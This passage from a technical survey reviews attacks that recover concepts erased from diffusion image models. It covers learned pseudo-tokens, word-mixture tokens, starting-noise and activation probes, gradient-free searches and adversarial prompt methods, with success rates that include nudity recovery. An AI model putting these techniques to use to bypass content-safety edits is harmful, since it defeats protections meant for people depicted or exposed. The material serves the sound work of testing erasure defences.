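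$$W_i^{\text{new}}\left(M^{-1}c\right)=W_i^{\text{old}}c\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

A single vector thus restores exactly the keys and values that the word "church" used to produce.

Fine-tuning changes each layer in its own way, and in general no single vector can satisfy them all. The attacker then has to settle for the best compromise. Gong and colleagues define it as the vector $c'$ that minimises the total squared mismatch, and give the solution:

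$$\min_{c'}\sum_i\lVert W_i^{\text{new}}c'-W_i^{\text{old}}c\rVert_2^2,\qquad c'=\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{new}}\Big)^{-1}\Big(\sum_i W_i^{\text{new}\top}W_i^{\text{old}}\Big)c.$$

In the RECE paper's experiments, the erased concept returned when the denoiser of a UCE model received $c'$, computed for that model, in place of the concept's encoding. The RECE method then erases $c'$ as well.

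The example also puts the whole edit in the map from text to keys and values. This is accurate for UCE and ESD-x, but for objects Pham and colleagues used ESD-u, which leaves the cross-attention layers unchanged. The word "church" produces the same keys and values in an ESD-u model as in the original, and the suppression happens elsewhere in the denoiser. Pseudo-tokens still brought most of the objects back. If an input filter means a barrier where text enters, the comparison can't be literally true of ESD-u. The filter would have to consist of changes spread through the denoiser that take effect mainly when the name's keys and values are present.

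The example also simplifies by letting the attacker choose the denoiser's input directly. A pseudo-token first passes through the text encoder, which is nonlinear, so "further away" in the example doesn't translate into a longer token embedding. In *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) found that the direction of a token embedding carries most of its meaning. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by direction include "apples", "fruit" and "peach", while the nearest by ordinary distance are unrelated fragments such as "altrin" and "lestwe".

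Textual inversion tends to produce very long vectors. Kim and colleagues report lengths that often exceed 20, compared with about 0.4 for real words. The extra length achieves little because each layer of the encoder rescales its input to a standard size before processing it. It mostly obscures the token's position in the sentence, which the encoder adds to the embedding as a separate vector. When Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier to read a token's position from the rescaled signal, it was right every time for ordinary tokens and almost never for tokens from standard textual inversion. Long vectors are also harder for later layers to adjust. On average, each block of the encoder turned a standard learned token by about 21 degrees, compared with 34 degrees for learned tokens kept at a normal length. This may be why a prompt for a painting of a learned dog in a Santa hat can produce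 the dog without the hat.

CLIP's encoder rescales its final output too, so no token can make it send the denoiser an arbitrarily long vector. In the example, there might be no token that produces $(50,-49)$. A strong partial edit could then block pseudo-tokens as well as removal would, but still fail against someone who feeds vectors directly into the denoiser.

### Ordinary words near the name

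If an edit acts like a filter around the concept's name, its effect should weaken as prompts move away from that name. In the two-dimensional example, the milder edit changes an input $(a,b)$ by $0.8a\,(-1,1)$, in proportion to how much of "church" the input contains. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested something similar with ordinary prompts. They grouped 79 everyday objects under 11 broader classes, such as cars and buses under vehicles, and added sizes, colours and materials to get 5,056 prompts. They examined six erasure methods, including ESD, UCE and RECE.

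Erasure weakened with distance from the erased concept. When Saha and colleagues erased a broad class such as "vehicle", the erasure failed on prompts for its members, such as "car", in more than 80% of cases across six categories. In one example, a model with "bird" erased still drew a "red bird". Averaged over all the prompts that the edits should have covered, a CLIP-based classifier found the target in 30.0% of images from UCE models and 32.8% from ESD models, compared with 92.7% before the edits. Concepts that the models should have kept were also damaged more the closer they were to the erased one. The classifier recognised these concepts in 92.2% of images before the edits, 66.9% after UCE and 53.9% after ESD.

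The affected region is wider than the exact name, though. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) erased five object classes at a time and then prompted the models with synonyms. ESD and UCE remained effective on synonyms of the erased objects, and both damaged synonyms of objects they should have preserved. The test probably overstates erasure somewhat, because the classifier gave the expected label to only 58.5% of the images that the unedited model made from synonyms. Still, a blacklist of names would not have blocked synonyms at all. The edits seem to cover a region without a sharp boundary, which includes "trash truck" when the target is "garbage truck" but often leaves out "car" when the target is "vehicle".

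### Tokens built from real words

The numbers in an ordinary pseudo-token have no obvious meaning, so finding one that works doesn't explain how it brings back the erased concept. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with SubAttack, an attack that builds its tokens from real words.

They adapted the idea from *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models* (Chefer, Lang and colleagues, 2023), which examines what an unedited model associates with a word. Its method, Conceptor, learns a pseudo-token from 100 pictures of a concept. The pseudo-token is a weighted sum of vocabulary embeddings, with no negative weights, and Conceptor keeps the 50 words with the largest weights. For one picture of a snake, the main words were "twisted" and "gecko", and a camel got its texture and colour from "cashmere".

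SubAttack runs a similar search on an erased model:

$$v_{\text{att}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=g_\Theta(v_i)\ge 0.$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th word and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. A small neural network $g_\Theta$ takes each word's embedding and returns its weight, so training adjusts this network instead of thousands of separate weights. The loss is the same as in textual inversion. Chen and colleagues trained the network on 100 pictures of the concept, which they generated with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4.

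Once the search has found one token, it removes that token's direction from every word in the vocabulary:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-\frac{v_{\text{att}}^{\top}v_i}{\lVert v_{\text{att}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{att}}.$$

It then starts again with the reduced vectors. Any token it builds from them is orthogonal to the first, so it has to find a different way to produce the same images. Only the first token is strictly a mixture of real words, since each later one is a mixture minus some amount of the tokens before it. Chen and colleagues normally learned five tokens and counted a success if any of them produced the concept.

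The rule against negative weights excludes the solution $(5,-4)$ from the two-dimensional example, because that solution subtracts field from church. Under the milder edit, adding any positive amounts of "church" and "field" gives a picture that is at most one-fifth church, so a mixture can succeed only if it includes other words, such as "kirk". Real embeddings are less tidy, because adding two words can cancel part of what each contributes, but the rule still makes pure overshooting harder.

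The words with the largest weights were mostly relevant to the concept. For an ESD model with garbage trucks erased, they included "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill". For ESD and UCE models with churches erased, they included religious names and places such as "mary" and "abbey", as well as "kirk". In Forget-Me-Not models and in models edited with SPM, which works through a small adapter, "church" itself was still a major component. Those models had also erased the name less thoroughly, and when prompted with "church" they still generated one for 51.6% and 43.8% of the test prompts, compared with 9.3% for ESD and 6.6% for UCE. So the search relied more on related words where the edit had suppressed the name well, which is consistent with the input-filter explanation.

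The word lists are weaker evidence than they first appear. By default, the search may use only the 5,000 words most similar to the target concept, about a tenth of the vocabulary, so related words were bound to turn up. In a test on an ESD model with nudity erased, letting the search use the full vocabulary cut the attack's success rate from 97.6% to 28.3%. A mixture also contains far more words than a list can show. For the church token on ESD, the 547 largest weights made up 90% of the sum of the squared weights, but the published word clouds draw on only the top 50.

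The garbage truck example shows that finding related words does not always recover the images. On the ESD model that gave "dumpster", "bin" and "landfill", SubAttack's success rate was only 31.3%, up from 4% with the name alone. Pham and colleagues had reached 57.0% for the same object with an unrestricted pseudo-token on their own ESD model. The two results are not directly comparable because the experiments used different pictures and separately trained models. Even so, the route through nearby words may be only part of what remains of the concept after erasure.

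Chen and colleagues say they recovered a linear residue of the concept that an attacker can reach, which may not be the concept's whole representation or the only such residue. They repeated the search 18 times on an ESD model with nudity erased, varying the pictures and the random seed, and learned 100 directions each time. On a scale where 1 means that two runs found the same 100-dimensional subspace, the average overlap was between 0.31 and 0.32, compared with 0.13 expected for random subspaces. The runs therefore had something in common, but most of what they found differed from run to run. Unrestricted pseudo-tokens also still worked after Chen and colleagues blocked 100 of these directions in a defence called SubDefense.

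Five orthogonal tokens don't necessarily bring back the erased concept in five separate ways. The tokens are orthogonal before they enter the text encoder, but the encoder may turn quite different inputs into similar outputs.

### Moving tokens to another model

Transfer between models is a more direct test of where a token gets its effect. Pham and colleagues learned a pseudo-token on a model with Van Gogh's style erased and then used it in the original Stable Diffusion, where it also produced his style. They regard this as further evidence that erasure only moves the concept elsewhere in token space. They show sample images but don't report a success rate.

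Chen and colleagues took tokens that SubAttack had learned on four kinds of erased model (ESD, Forget-Me-Not, UCE and SPM) and tested them in the original model. Success rates were above 80% for every concept tested, and ranged from 84.3% to 92.6% for churches. The researchers conclude that the erased models inherited these associations from the original. The result is evidence against the possibility that the tokens exploit some accident of the edited weights and would not work in another model. It is weaker evidence about what the edit did, because any reasonable mixture of church-related words should produce churches in the unedited model, and even an overshooting vector such as $(5,-4)$ would still push the original strongly towards a church.

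Transfer from one erased model to another is harder to explain away, since the methods alter different parts of the network in different ways. These are the results for churches:

| Token learned on | Used on | By name (%) | SubAttack (%) | Concept Inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | UCE | 6.55 | 83.77 | 70.11 |
| ESD | SPM | 43.78 | 92.00 | 92.78 |
| ESD | Forget-Me-Not | 51.56 | 92.89 | 91.00 |
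| Forget-Me-Not | UCE | 6.55 | 79.33 | not reported |
| SPM | UCE | 6.55 | 68.33 | not reported |
| UCE | Forget-Me-Not | 51.56 | 78.77 | not reported |
| UCE | ESD | 9.33 | 42.44 | not reported |

The most striking transfer is from ESD to UCE, because UCE suppressed the name so well. Tokens learned on ESD succeeded on the UCE model in 83.77% of cases, slightly more than the 82.67% for tokens learned on UCE itself. A vector that only compensated for ESD's edit should have done much worse. Tokens would transfer this well if they used associations that neither method removed, as the "kirk" vector does.

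Concept Inversion's unrestricted vectors transferred less reliably than SubAttack's. For churches, a vector learned on ESD scored 70.11% on UCE, compared with 81.89% for one learned on UCE. For Van Gogh's style, the transferred vector scored 43.56% on UCE, while typing the artist's name scored 71.44%. Unrestricted vectors may owe more of their success to overshooting, which depends on the edit. But SubAttack also had five tokens to try on each prompt and Concept Inversion had one, so some of SubAttack's lead comes from the extra attempts. On one ESD model with nudity erased, SubAttack's average success rate was 61.7% with its first token alone and 78.0% with all five.

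Transfer in the opposite direction was much weaker. Tokens learned on UCE worked on ESD in 42.44% of cases, compared with 91.33% for tokens learned on ESD itself. ESD probably closes some routes to the concept that UCE leaves open, so a token learned on UCE may rely on a route that ESD has closed. A token learned on ESD has to use a route that survived the more extensive edit, and that route is more likely to be open in other models too.

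### Recovery by routes other than the prompt

If erasure mainly affects how the denoiser responds to certain text, it should also be possible to recover images without new text. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) searched for starting noise instead of a token. For each picture of an erased concept, they looked for a latent $z_T$ from which the erased model would reproduce it. They found such latents for models from all nine erasure methods they tested. These latents were usually about as probable under the normal sampling distribution as latents for pictures of ordinary things. The researchers suggest that some of the models had erased a concept "via a text proxy" without forgetting it. Their search used captions of the pictures, so text still played some part.

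Xiang and colleagues used an empty prompt and searched for starting noise instead. Their attack, TINA+, is a newer version of TINA, and it recovered erased concepts from models edited with twelve methods. They take this as evidence that erasure often cuts the link between text and image but leaves the visual knowledge in place. But they also found that an unconstrained search can make even a randomly initialised model reproduce a target picture, so they added a penalty that keeps the search close to the path a normal diffusion process would follow. Starting noise has 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so it can hold much more information about a particular picture than a pseudo-token can.

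In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed activations inside the denoiser without altering the prompt or the noise. They first recorded how the original model's activations differed between matched prompts, such as one for a cat and one for a dog in the same scene. They then built a fixed direction from a few dozen features of that difference and added it to the erased model's activations while it processed a prompt for a cat. This should bring the cat back if the later layers can still draw one but no longer receive the right signal.

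The intervention often worked for four objects (cats, bicycles, trucks and fire hydrants). The average detection rate was 85% on ESD-x models and 82.5% on UCE models, both of which have edited cross-attention layers. On ESD-u models, the average was 52%, with 100% for bicycles and only 10% for cats. Random directions of the same strength rarely had any effect on these models. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene and, for each model, these figures use whichever worked better, so they are biased somewhat upward. Still, the difference between the methods fits the idea that edits to cross-attention mostly block a signal from entering, while ESD-u also interferes with its later processing.

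The directions come from the original model, and Shi and colleagues point out that some of the missing concept may come from the directions rather than the edited model. The probe also failed on most artistic styles. It recovered Van Gogh's style in only 12% of images from an ESD-x model and 15% from a UCE model, although learned tokens easily bring that style back in models edited with either method. A failure therefore shows only that the probe did not recover the concept with the direction and strength they tried.

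## Why the search needs gradients and when it can do without them

Concept Inversion changes none of the erased model's weights, but it uses nearly all of them at every step. The usual search works out how the loss depends on the embedding by differentiating through the weights, so it needs a copy of the model whose weights it can read, though it never changes them. Differentiating through weights is easy to confuse with changing them. *Mix-Opt* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2025), a paper on personalising image models with little memory, wrongly lists textual inversion among the methods that "update model weights".

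### The path from the loss to the vector

Each update consists of a forward pass, which gives the error in the predicted noise, and a backward pass, which traces that error back to $v$. The backward pass begins at the denoiser's output and works back through the U-Net to the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters as keys and values. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 of these layers, and their contributions add up:

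$$\nabla_c\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{16}\left[W_K^{(\ell)\top}\,\nabla_{K^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}+W_V^{(\ell)\top}\,\nabla_{V^{(\ell)}}\mathcal{L}\right].$$

This gives one gradient vector for each position in the prompt. The backward pass continues through the layers of the text encoder and stops at the row for $S_*$ in the embedding table. In CLIP's text encoder, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so $v$ affects the output only at the placeholder and later positions. The final gradient combines these effects into 768 numbers, one for each coordinate of $v$.

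The weights appear in this calculation only as fixed multipliers. Textual inversion skips the further gradients, one for each weight matrix, that fine-tuning would need. It still needs extra memory, because the software must store the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them.

The formula also shows how an edit can slow the search down. In the two-dimensional example, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors in the picture's church and field numbers. After the milder edit, the gradient is proportional to

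$$W^\top e=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\,e_1+0.8\,e_2\\ e_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The church error reaches the vector at a fifth of its strength after the milder edit, at a fiftieth after the stronger edit, and not at all after complete removal. Plain gradient descent would need roughly 140 times as many steps against the stronger edit as against the milder one. The exact ratio won't carry over to a real model, but the effect may explain some failures of searches that stopped after 1,000 updates.

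### What the gradient saves

Without a backward pass, the most direct way to find the gradient is to nudge one coordinate of $v$ at a time and see how the loss responds:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial v_i}\approx\frac{\mathcal{L}(v+\mu u_i)-\mathcal{L}(v)}{\mu}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the unit vector for coordinate $i$ and $\mu$ is a small number. With 768 coordinates, a single update takes 769 forward passes, one for each nudged coordinate and one at $v$ itself. All of them must use the same picture, noise and step $t$, or random differences would hide the effect of the nudge. Backpropagation gets the same 768 numbers from one forward and one backward pass, and a backward pass usually takes no more compute than two forward passes.

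*Efficient Personalization of Quantized Diffusion Model without Backpropagation* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds that give a rough idea of the time involved. On one consumer graphics card, its forward-only runs made about 48 passes per second. At that rate, 1,000 updates by finite differences would take nearly four and a half hours. Ordinary textual inversion made 9.42 updates per second on the same card, so 1,000 would take under two minutes. The forward-only runs used a model with lower numerical precision, so the real gap is probably wider. An attacker willing to wait a few hours could still run the search without gradients.

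A cheaper estimate nudges all the coordinates at once, in a few random directions:

$$\hat g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathcal{L}(v+\mu e_i)-\mathcal{L}(v)}{\mu}\,e_i,$$

where each $e_i$ is now a vector of 768 random Gaussian numbers. This takes $n+1$ forward passes. For small $\mu$ it equals the true gradient on average, but any single estimate is very noisy. With $n=2$ in 768 dimensions, the estimate typically points about 87 degrees away from the true gradient. Almost all of each step is therefore random, and the search only makes progress because the random parts cancel over thousands of steps while the small useful part accumulates.

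### Pseudo-tokens learned with forward passes only

*Gradient-Free Textual Inversion* (Fei, Fan and Huang, 2023) was the first attempt to learn a pseudo-token without gradients, and it came within a year of textual inversion. The method is meant for people who can run a model but can't differentiate through it. It uses CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that keeps a probability distribution over candidate vectors. At each step it draws 30 candidates, computes the denoising loss for each and shifts the distribution towards the best ones.

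Evolution strategies slow down badly in high dimensions, so Fei and colleagues searched a smaller space:

$$v=v_0+Pq,\qquad q\in\mathbb{R}^{256}.$$

The matrix $P$ is fixed, and the search changes only the 256 numbers in $q$. $P$ can be built from the 256 directions in which the embeddings of real words vary most. The starting vector $v_0$ is a weighted average of the whole vocabulary, with more weight on words that CLIP scores as similar to the user's pictures. Results from this start looked about as good after 5,000 steps as results from a random start did after 10,000.

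Eight people then judged whether the images generated for each of 50 concepts matched the original concept. They accepted 88.2% of the images from this method, 81.3% of those from ordinary textual inversion and 57.6% of those from an evolution strategy in the full space. The reduced space clearly helped. The lead over ordinary textual inversion is less convincing, because Fei and colleagues evaluated each candidate on a batch of 20 but used a batch size of one for the gradient-based runs. The search also took a lot of computation, at 8,000 to 13,000 steps with 30 candidates each.

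Two years later, Seo and colleagues used the random-direction method on a quantised version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which stores most weights as 8-bit integers so that it fits on small devices. One can backpropagate through such a model by converting the weights back to higher precision, as the method QLoRA does, but this uses a lot of memory. Their method, ZOODiP, avoids backpropagation by trying two random directions per update, which takes three forward passes.

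ZOODiP reduces the noise in two ways. It keeps the last 128 versions of the token, finds the directions in which they hardly varied and removes those directions from the next gradient estimates. It also trains only on the noisier diffusion steps, from 500 to 900 out of 1,000, where Seo and colleagues found that the text has more influence on the picture. They compared it with the two earlier methods on 30 subjects:

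| Search | Updates | Forward passes per update | Memory (GB) | Similarity to the pictures, DINO | Similarity to the pictures, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 5,000 | 1, plus a backward pass | 6.75 | 0.559 | 0.778 |
| ZOODiP | 30,000 | 3 | 2.37 | 0.558 | 0.772 |
| Gradient-Free Textual Inversion, rerun | 13,000 | 30 | 2.37 | 0.011 | 0.540 |

DINO is an image network that is more sensitive than CLIP to whether two pictures show the same individual object. On both measures, ZOODiP's tokens were practically as good as those learned with gradients. The 1.7-fold training speedup that Seo and colleagues describe is per update. At the reported speeds, all 30,000 updates take about 31 minutes, compared with about nine minutes for ordinary textual inversion. The extra time is modest for a method that does without gradients, and far less than finite differences would need.

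Fei and colleagues' method failed almost completely when Seo and colleagues reran it, in contrast to the original results. Seo and colleagues used a batch size of one for every method, and a ranking of candidates based on a single noisy image is probably too erratic to guide an evolution strategy. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against small batches than against evolution strategies in general.

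Forward-only search works partly because few of a token's dimensions matter. Seo and colleagues took a token learned with gradients and reset all but its 256 most changed components to their starting values, and the model still drew the right object. On one test object, forward-only search reached a DINO similarity of 0.569 with the two noise-reduction techniques and still reached 0.505 without them.

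Forward-only training did much worse when Choi and colleagues applied it to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights with far more parameters than one token. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adapters trained this way reached a DINO similarity of 0.22, compared with 0.64 when trained by backpropagation. The method worked better after some ordinary fine-tuning, when the model could already roughly reproduce the subject. A token search on an erased model might similarly benefit from starting with a vector learned on another copy of Stable Diffusion. *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* (2024) looks for tokens that transfer between models in this way, although it finds them by gradient descent.

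Some methods appear to do without gradients but use them at an earlier stage. *Zero-Shot Personalization of Objects via Textual Inversion* (2026) trains a network that predicts the embedding for a new picture in two seconds, compared with 2,400 for ordinary textual inversion. That network learns from embeddings produced by textual inversion, which needs gradients. The method also fine-tunes the diffusion model, which would break the rule that the erased model's weights stay fixed.

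### Forward-only tests on erased models

Neither Fei and colleagues nor Seo and colleagues tested an erased model, but both methods need only the loss, so they don't depend on the model being unedited. The search might be harder on an erased model, because a vector that works by overshooting may lie outside the 256 directions in which real words vary most, and a strong edit weakens the signal, which is already estimated with noise. But SubAttack's first token is a mixture of real words and often works, so at least some useful vectors lie close to the vocabulary.

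The nearest test on erased models searches for ordinary text instead of a vector. Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, trained a language model to write prompts for an erased image model. The language model writes eight prompts at a time, and each prompt $y$ earns a reward for how much it improves the noise predictions for a picture of the erased concept:

$$R(y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},t_k)\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k},c(y),t_k)\rVert^2\Big).$$

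The first term is the error with an empty prompt and the second is the error with $y$, averaged over $K=12$ diffusion steps. This score uses the textual inversion loss. Training backpropagates through the language model but not through the image model, so it needs only the image model's predictions.

On models from which ESD had erased the object, Kolton and colleagues' attack succeeded 96% of the time for churches and 98% for parachutes, compared with 14% and 4% for the original prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts using the image model's gradients, reached 60% and 54%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Kolton and colleagues took the UnlearnDiffAtk figures from an earlier paper and counted a success if any of several sampled prompts worked. They also trained separately for each test case and could stop as soon as a prompt succeeded. However, a single language model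 trained on all the cases together still reached 84% and 94%. The denoising loss therefore carries enough information to recover erased objects without a gradient from the image model.

Even the loss is not always necessary. Lu and colleagues kept the ordinary prompt and added extra random noise after each denoising step, so that the sampler wandered further than usual. They tried seven noise strengths and kept the image that CLIP considered closest to the erased concept. These are the shares of images in which a classifier found the concept, averaged over object and style concepts:

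| Erased model | Ordinary prompt (%) | Extra noise, no search (%) | Textual inversion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 30.7 | 65.9 |
| UCE | 4.4 | 21.9 | 71.2 |

The noise probe came close to textual inversion on ESD-u without optimising anything, although picking the best of several images favours the probe. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* (2026) describes a simpler version of the same problem, in which a concept seems erased with one starting noise but reappears with another under the same prompt.

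These results show that recovery does not require gradients. Gradients are still the practical way to learn a pseudo-token for anyone who has the weights, because they are faster and give a cleaner signal. Releasing an erased model only in a form that can't be differentiated would slow the search but probably not stop it.

### Why an attacker with the weights would not simply fine-tune

Pham and colleagues assume that the attacker has access to the erased model's weights but may not change them, knows the erasure method, can find example pictures of the concept, and has a fair amount of computing power. Knowing the method matters mainly for negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion. Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it was. Pham and colleagues used a data-centre GPU, but textual inversion in Seo and colleagues' comparison needed only 6.75 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers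 have.

To collect example pictures, the attacker must also know which concept was erased. A developer may not publish the list of erased concepts, for instance if it names people who asked for protection. Deng and colleagues showed that erased concepts can be identified from the weights. Their method, TRACER, subtracts the original model's weights from the edited ones and looks for the words whose encodings best explain the difference. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one object erased, it identified the object in every model tested, across twelve erasure methods. It takes seconds and generates no images, but it needs the original weights and a vocabulary that includes the erased concept.

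The experiment forbids changing the model's weights, which excludes what Pham and colleagues call the "trivial" route of fine-tuning. With enough pictures, fine-tuning can teach a model something it never knew, so a successful recovery would reveal little about the erasure. Concept Inversion is a more useful test because a pseudo-token changes only the input. Pham and colleagues therefore recommend that developers run it on their own erased models, and developers have the access it requires.

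File size is another possible reason to prefer a token, but a weaker one. A token is far smaller than a whole fine-tuned model, but adapters have narrowed that gap. The QLoRA adapter in Seo and colleagues' comparison took up 1.63 megabytes, about 500 times the size of a token but still small enough to share easily.

A token has an advantage where users can supply embeddings but can't modify the model. For example, a company might run an erased model on its own servers and let customers upload pseudo-tokens for their products or characters. If the same weights are public, an attacker can learn the token on their own computer and upload it. If the weights are private, the attacker can try a token learned on a related model, or search using only the finished pictures. That search would be very slow, because ZOODiP's 30,000 updates use 90,000 loss evaluations, and each would require generating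 a whole picture and scoring it with a detector.

### When the only input is text

Most people use image models through a text box, which gives them no access to gradients and no way to insert a vector. They can't enter a pseudo-token by typing unless the operator has added it to the vocabulary.

| What the user can do | Insert a free vector | Read the denoising loss | Backpropagate | Possible search for a pseudo-token |
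|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download the full model | yes | yes | yes | Ordinary Concept Inversion |
| Run a forward-only copy | yes | yes | no | Random directions or an evolution strategy |
| Upload embeddings and receive pictures | yes | no | no | Tokens learned elsewhere, or a very slow search |
| Type prompts and receive pictures | no | no | no | None |

One workaround is to replace the learned vector with the nearest real token. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026) does this for a language model that accepts only text. It searches among continuous vectors, then rounds each one to the closest vocabulary entries, which moved the vectors by 0.12 on average in a normalised embedding space. Pseudo-tokens from ordinary textual inversion are much harder to round because their vectors are so long. Real words have a length of about 0.4, so a pseudo-token of length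 20 is at least 19.6 units from the nearest one, and replacing it with that word discards nearly all of the learned information. Matching by direction instead of distance would help only if a real word pointed the same way.

A free vector therefore requires embedding-level access but not gradients. Removing that access blocks the pseudo-token, but a different starting noise or choice of words may still bring the concept back. *PromptEvolver* (2026) describes several methods that find a readable prompt for a given picture without access to a model's internals.

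Attacks that produce typed prompts also differ in how much access their search needs, and the usual labels can obscure this. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) classes Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion as black-box attacks but says that both use the target's text encoder. Many versions of Stable Diffusion share a public text encoder, so an attacker can obtain it without access to the erased denoiser.

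## Related searches that end in ordinary text

An attacker who can only type prompts needs a discrete prompt attack, which produces a string of real vocabulary tokens instead of a vector. Papers often group such attacks with Concept Inversion. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) runs Concept Inversion alongside two prompt searches, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, and *FlowErase-RL* describes a third, MMA-Diffusion, as generating "an adversarial text embedding". Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion use embeddings in intermediate steps, but both output text. Weng and colleagues' benchmark sorts them more clearly by treating typed prompts and learned embeddings as separate kinds of input.

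### Free vectors and real tokens

A pseudo-token's embedding can be any vector, but each position in a typed prompt can hold only one of 49,408 tokens. Even so, three positions allow about 120 trillion combinations, too many to try one by one.

Every real token also has an embedding vector, so a perfect search over free vectors could never do worse than a perfect search over text of the same length. It could do much better if the only vectors that still produced the erased concept after an edit were ones that match no word, such as $(5,-4)$ in the two-dimensional example.

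Rounding a finished pseudo-token to real words rarely works, so discrete prompt attacks take real tokens into account during the search. They differ mainly in how they do this and in which networks they require.

### Ring-A-Bell

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, designed an attack that can prepare its prompts before anyone has touched the target model. It starts from $N$ pairs of prompts that match except for the concept. For churches, one pair might be "a church on a hill" and "a barn on a hill". Ring-A-Bell encodes both prompts, subtracts one encoding from the other and averages the differences:

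$$r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[c(y_i^{+})-c(y_i^{-})\right].$$

Here $y_i^{+}$ is the prompt with the concept, $y_i^{-}$ is the paired prompt without it, and $c(y)$ is the text encoder's output for a prompt $y$. Taking the difference removes the hill, and averaging over many pairs removes most of what is specific to barns. The remaining direction $r$ should represent the concept in general.

The attack then adds this direction to the encoding of an ordinary prompt $y_0$, with a strength $s$, and looks for a string of $K$ real tokens whose encoding comes closest to the sum:

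$$\min_{y\in V^K}\;\big\lVert c(y)-\left[c(y_0)+s\,r\right]\big\rVert^2,$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. The target in brackets is a free vector, and at this point Ring-A-Bell resembles pseudo-token learning. But the image model never receives that vector. It receives only the tokens that approximate it.

Ring-A-Bell searches with a genetic algorithm. It begins with 200 random token strings and scores each by its distance from the target. Over 3,000 generations it keeps the better strings, splices them together and changes some of their tokens at random. The search only runs the text encoder forwards, so it uses no gradients, and it doesn't use the erased denoiser until it tests the finished prompts.

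The two-dimensional example shows why adding a direction can get around an edit. Suppose the pairs contrast churches with fields, so that $r=(1,0)-(0,1)=(1,-1)$, and the starting prompt is for a field. The target is then $(s,1-s)$, and the milder edit turns it into

$$W\begin{pmatrix}s\\1-s\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2\,s\\1-0.2\,s\end{pmatrix}.$$

The picture shows more church as $s$ grows, and at $s=5$ it shows only church. The target at that strength is $(5,-4)$, the same vector that bypassed the edit earlier. Calculating the right strength requires $W$, which isn't available to Ring-A-Bell, so its users have to try several strengths. The method also needs a string of real tokens whose encoding lies near the target, and such a string may not exist.

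Hsu and colleagues tested the attack only on nudity and violence. For nudity, they generated one image from each of 95 benchmark prompts. An ESD model produced nudity for 12.63% of the original prompts and for 35.79% after Ring-A-Bell rewrote them with one setting of length and strength. The rate rose to 55.79% when a prompt counted as a success if any of three such settings worked.

The last figure, 35.79%, is based on three images per prompt, while the others are based on one. The extra attempts alone would not explain the increase, since three independent images with a 12.63% success rate each would succeed at least once for no more than a third of the prompts. The original prompts are a bigger problem for the comparison, because many of them never mention nudity. Ring-A-Bell also raised the rate on unedited Stable Diffusion, from 52.63% to 93.68%, so part of the increase on ESD probably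 comes from putting more of the concept into the prompt, which plain wording could do as well. The edit still blocked a large share of the rewritten prompts, which succeeded 35.79% of the time on ESD and 93.68% on the unedited model.

Using gradients from the text encoder did not clearly help. When Hsu and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with PEZ, a gradient-based method for finding real tokens, the nudity rate fell from 35.79% to 11.58% on ESD but rose from 34.74% to 56.84% against a negative prompt.

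Ring-A-Bell looks much weaker on objects and styles. In figures that Kolton and colleagues reproduce from an earlier paper, it succeeded on ESD models in 2% of cases for churches, 6% for parachutes and none for Van Gogh's style, while UnlearnDiffAtk reached 66%, 48% and 36%. The 2% for churches is below the 9.33% that plain prompts reached on Chen and colleagues' ESD model, so a rewritten prompt may even do worse than a plain one.

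### MMA-Diffusion and MMP-Attack

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *MMA-Diffusion*, combined a search for prompts with changes to input images. Much of their paper concerns safety filters, which are separate from concept erasure, and only the prompt search is comparable with Concept Inversion. The attacker writes a plain prompt $y_{\text{tar}}$ for the picture they want, and the search looks for a different string of tokens with nearly the same encoding:

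$$\max_{y}\;\cos\!\big(\bar c(y_{\text{tar}}),\,\bar c(y)\big).$$

The bar marks a single summary vector for the whole prompt, and the cosine measures how closely two such vectors point in the same direction. This objective uses neither images nor the denoiser.

MMA-Diffusion does use gradients, but they pass only through the text encoder. Let $J$ be the cosine similarity and $e_i$ the embedding at position $i$. One can write $e_i=\sum_j s_{ij}v_j$, where $v_j$ is the embedding of token $j$ and $s_{ij}$ is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for all the others. The chain rule then gives

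$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s_{ij}}=v_j^{\top}\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_i},$$

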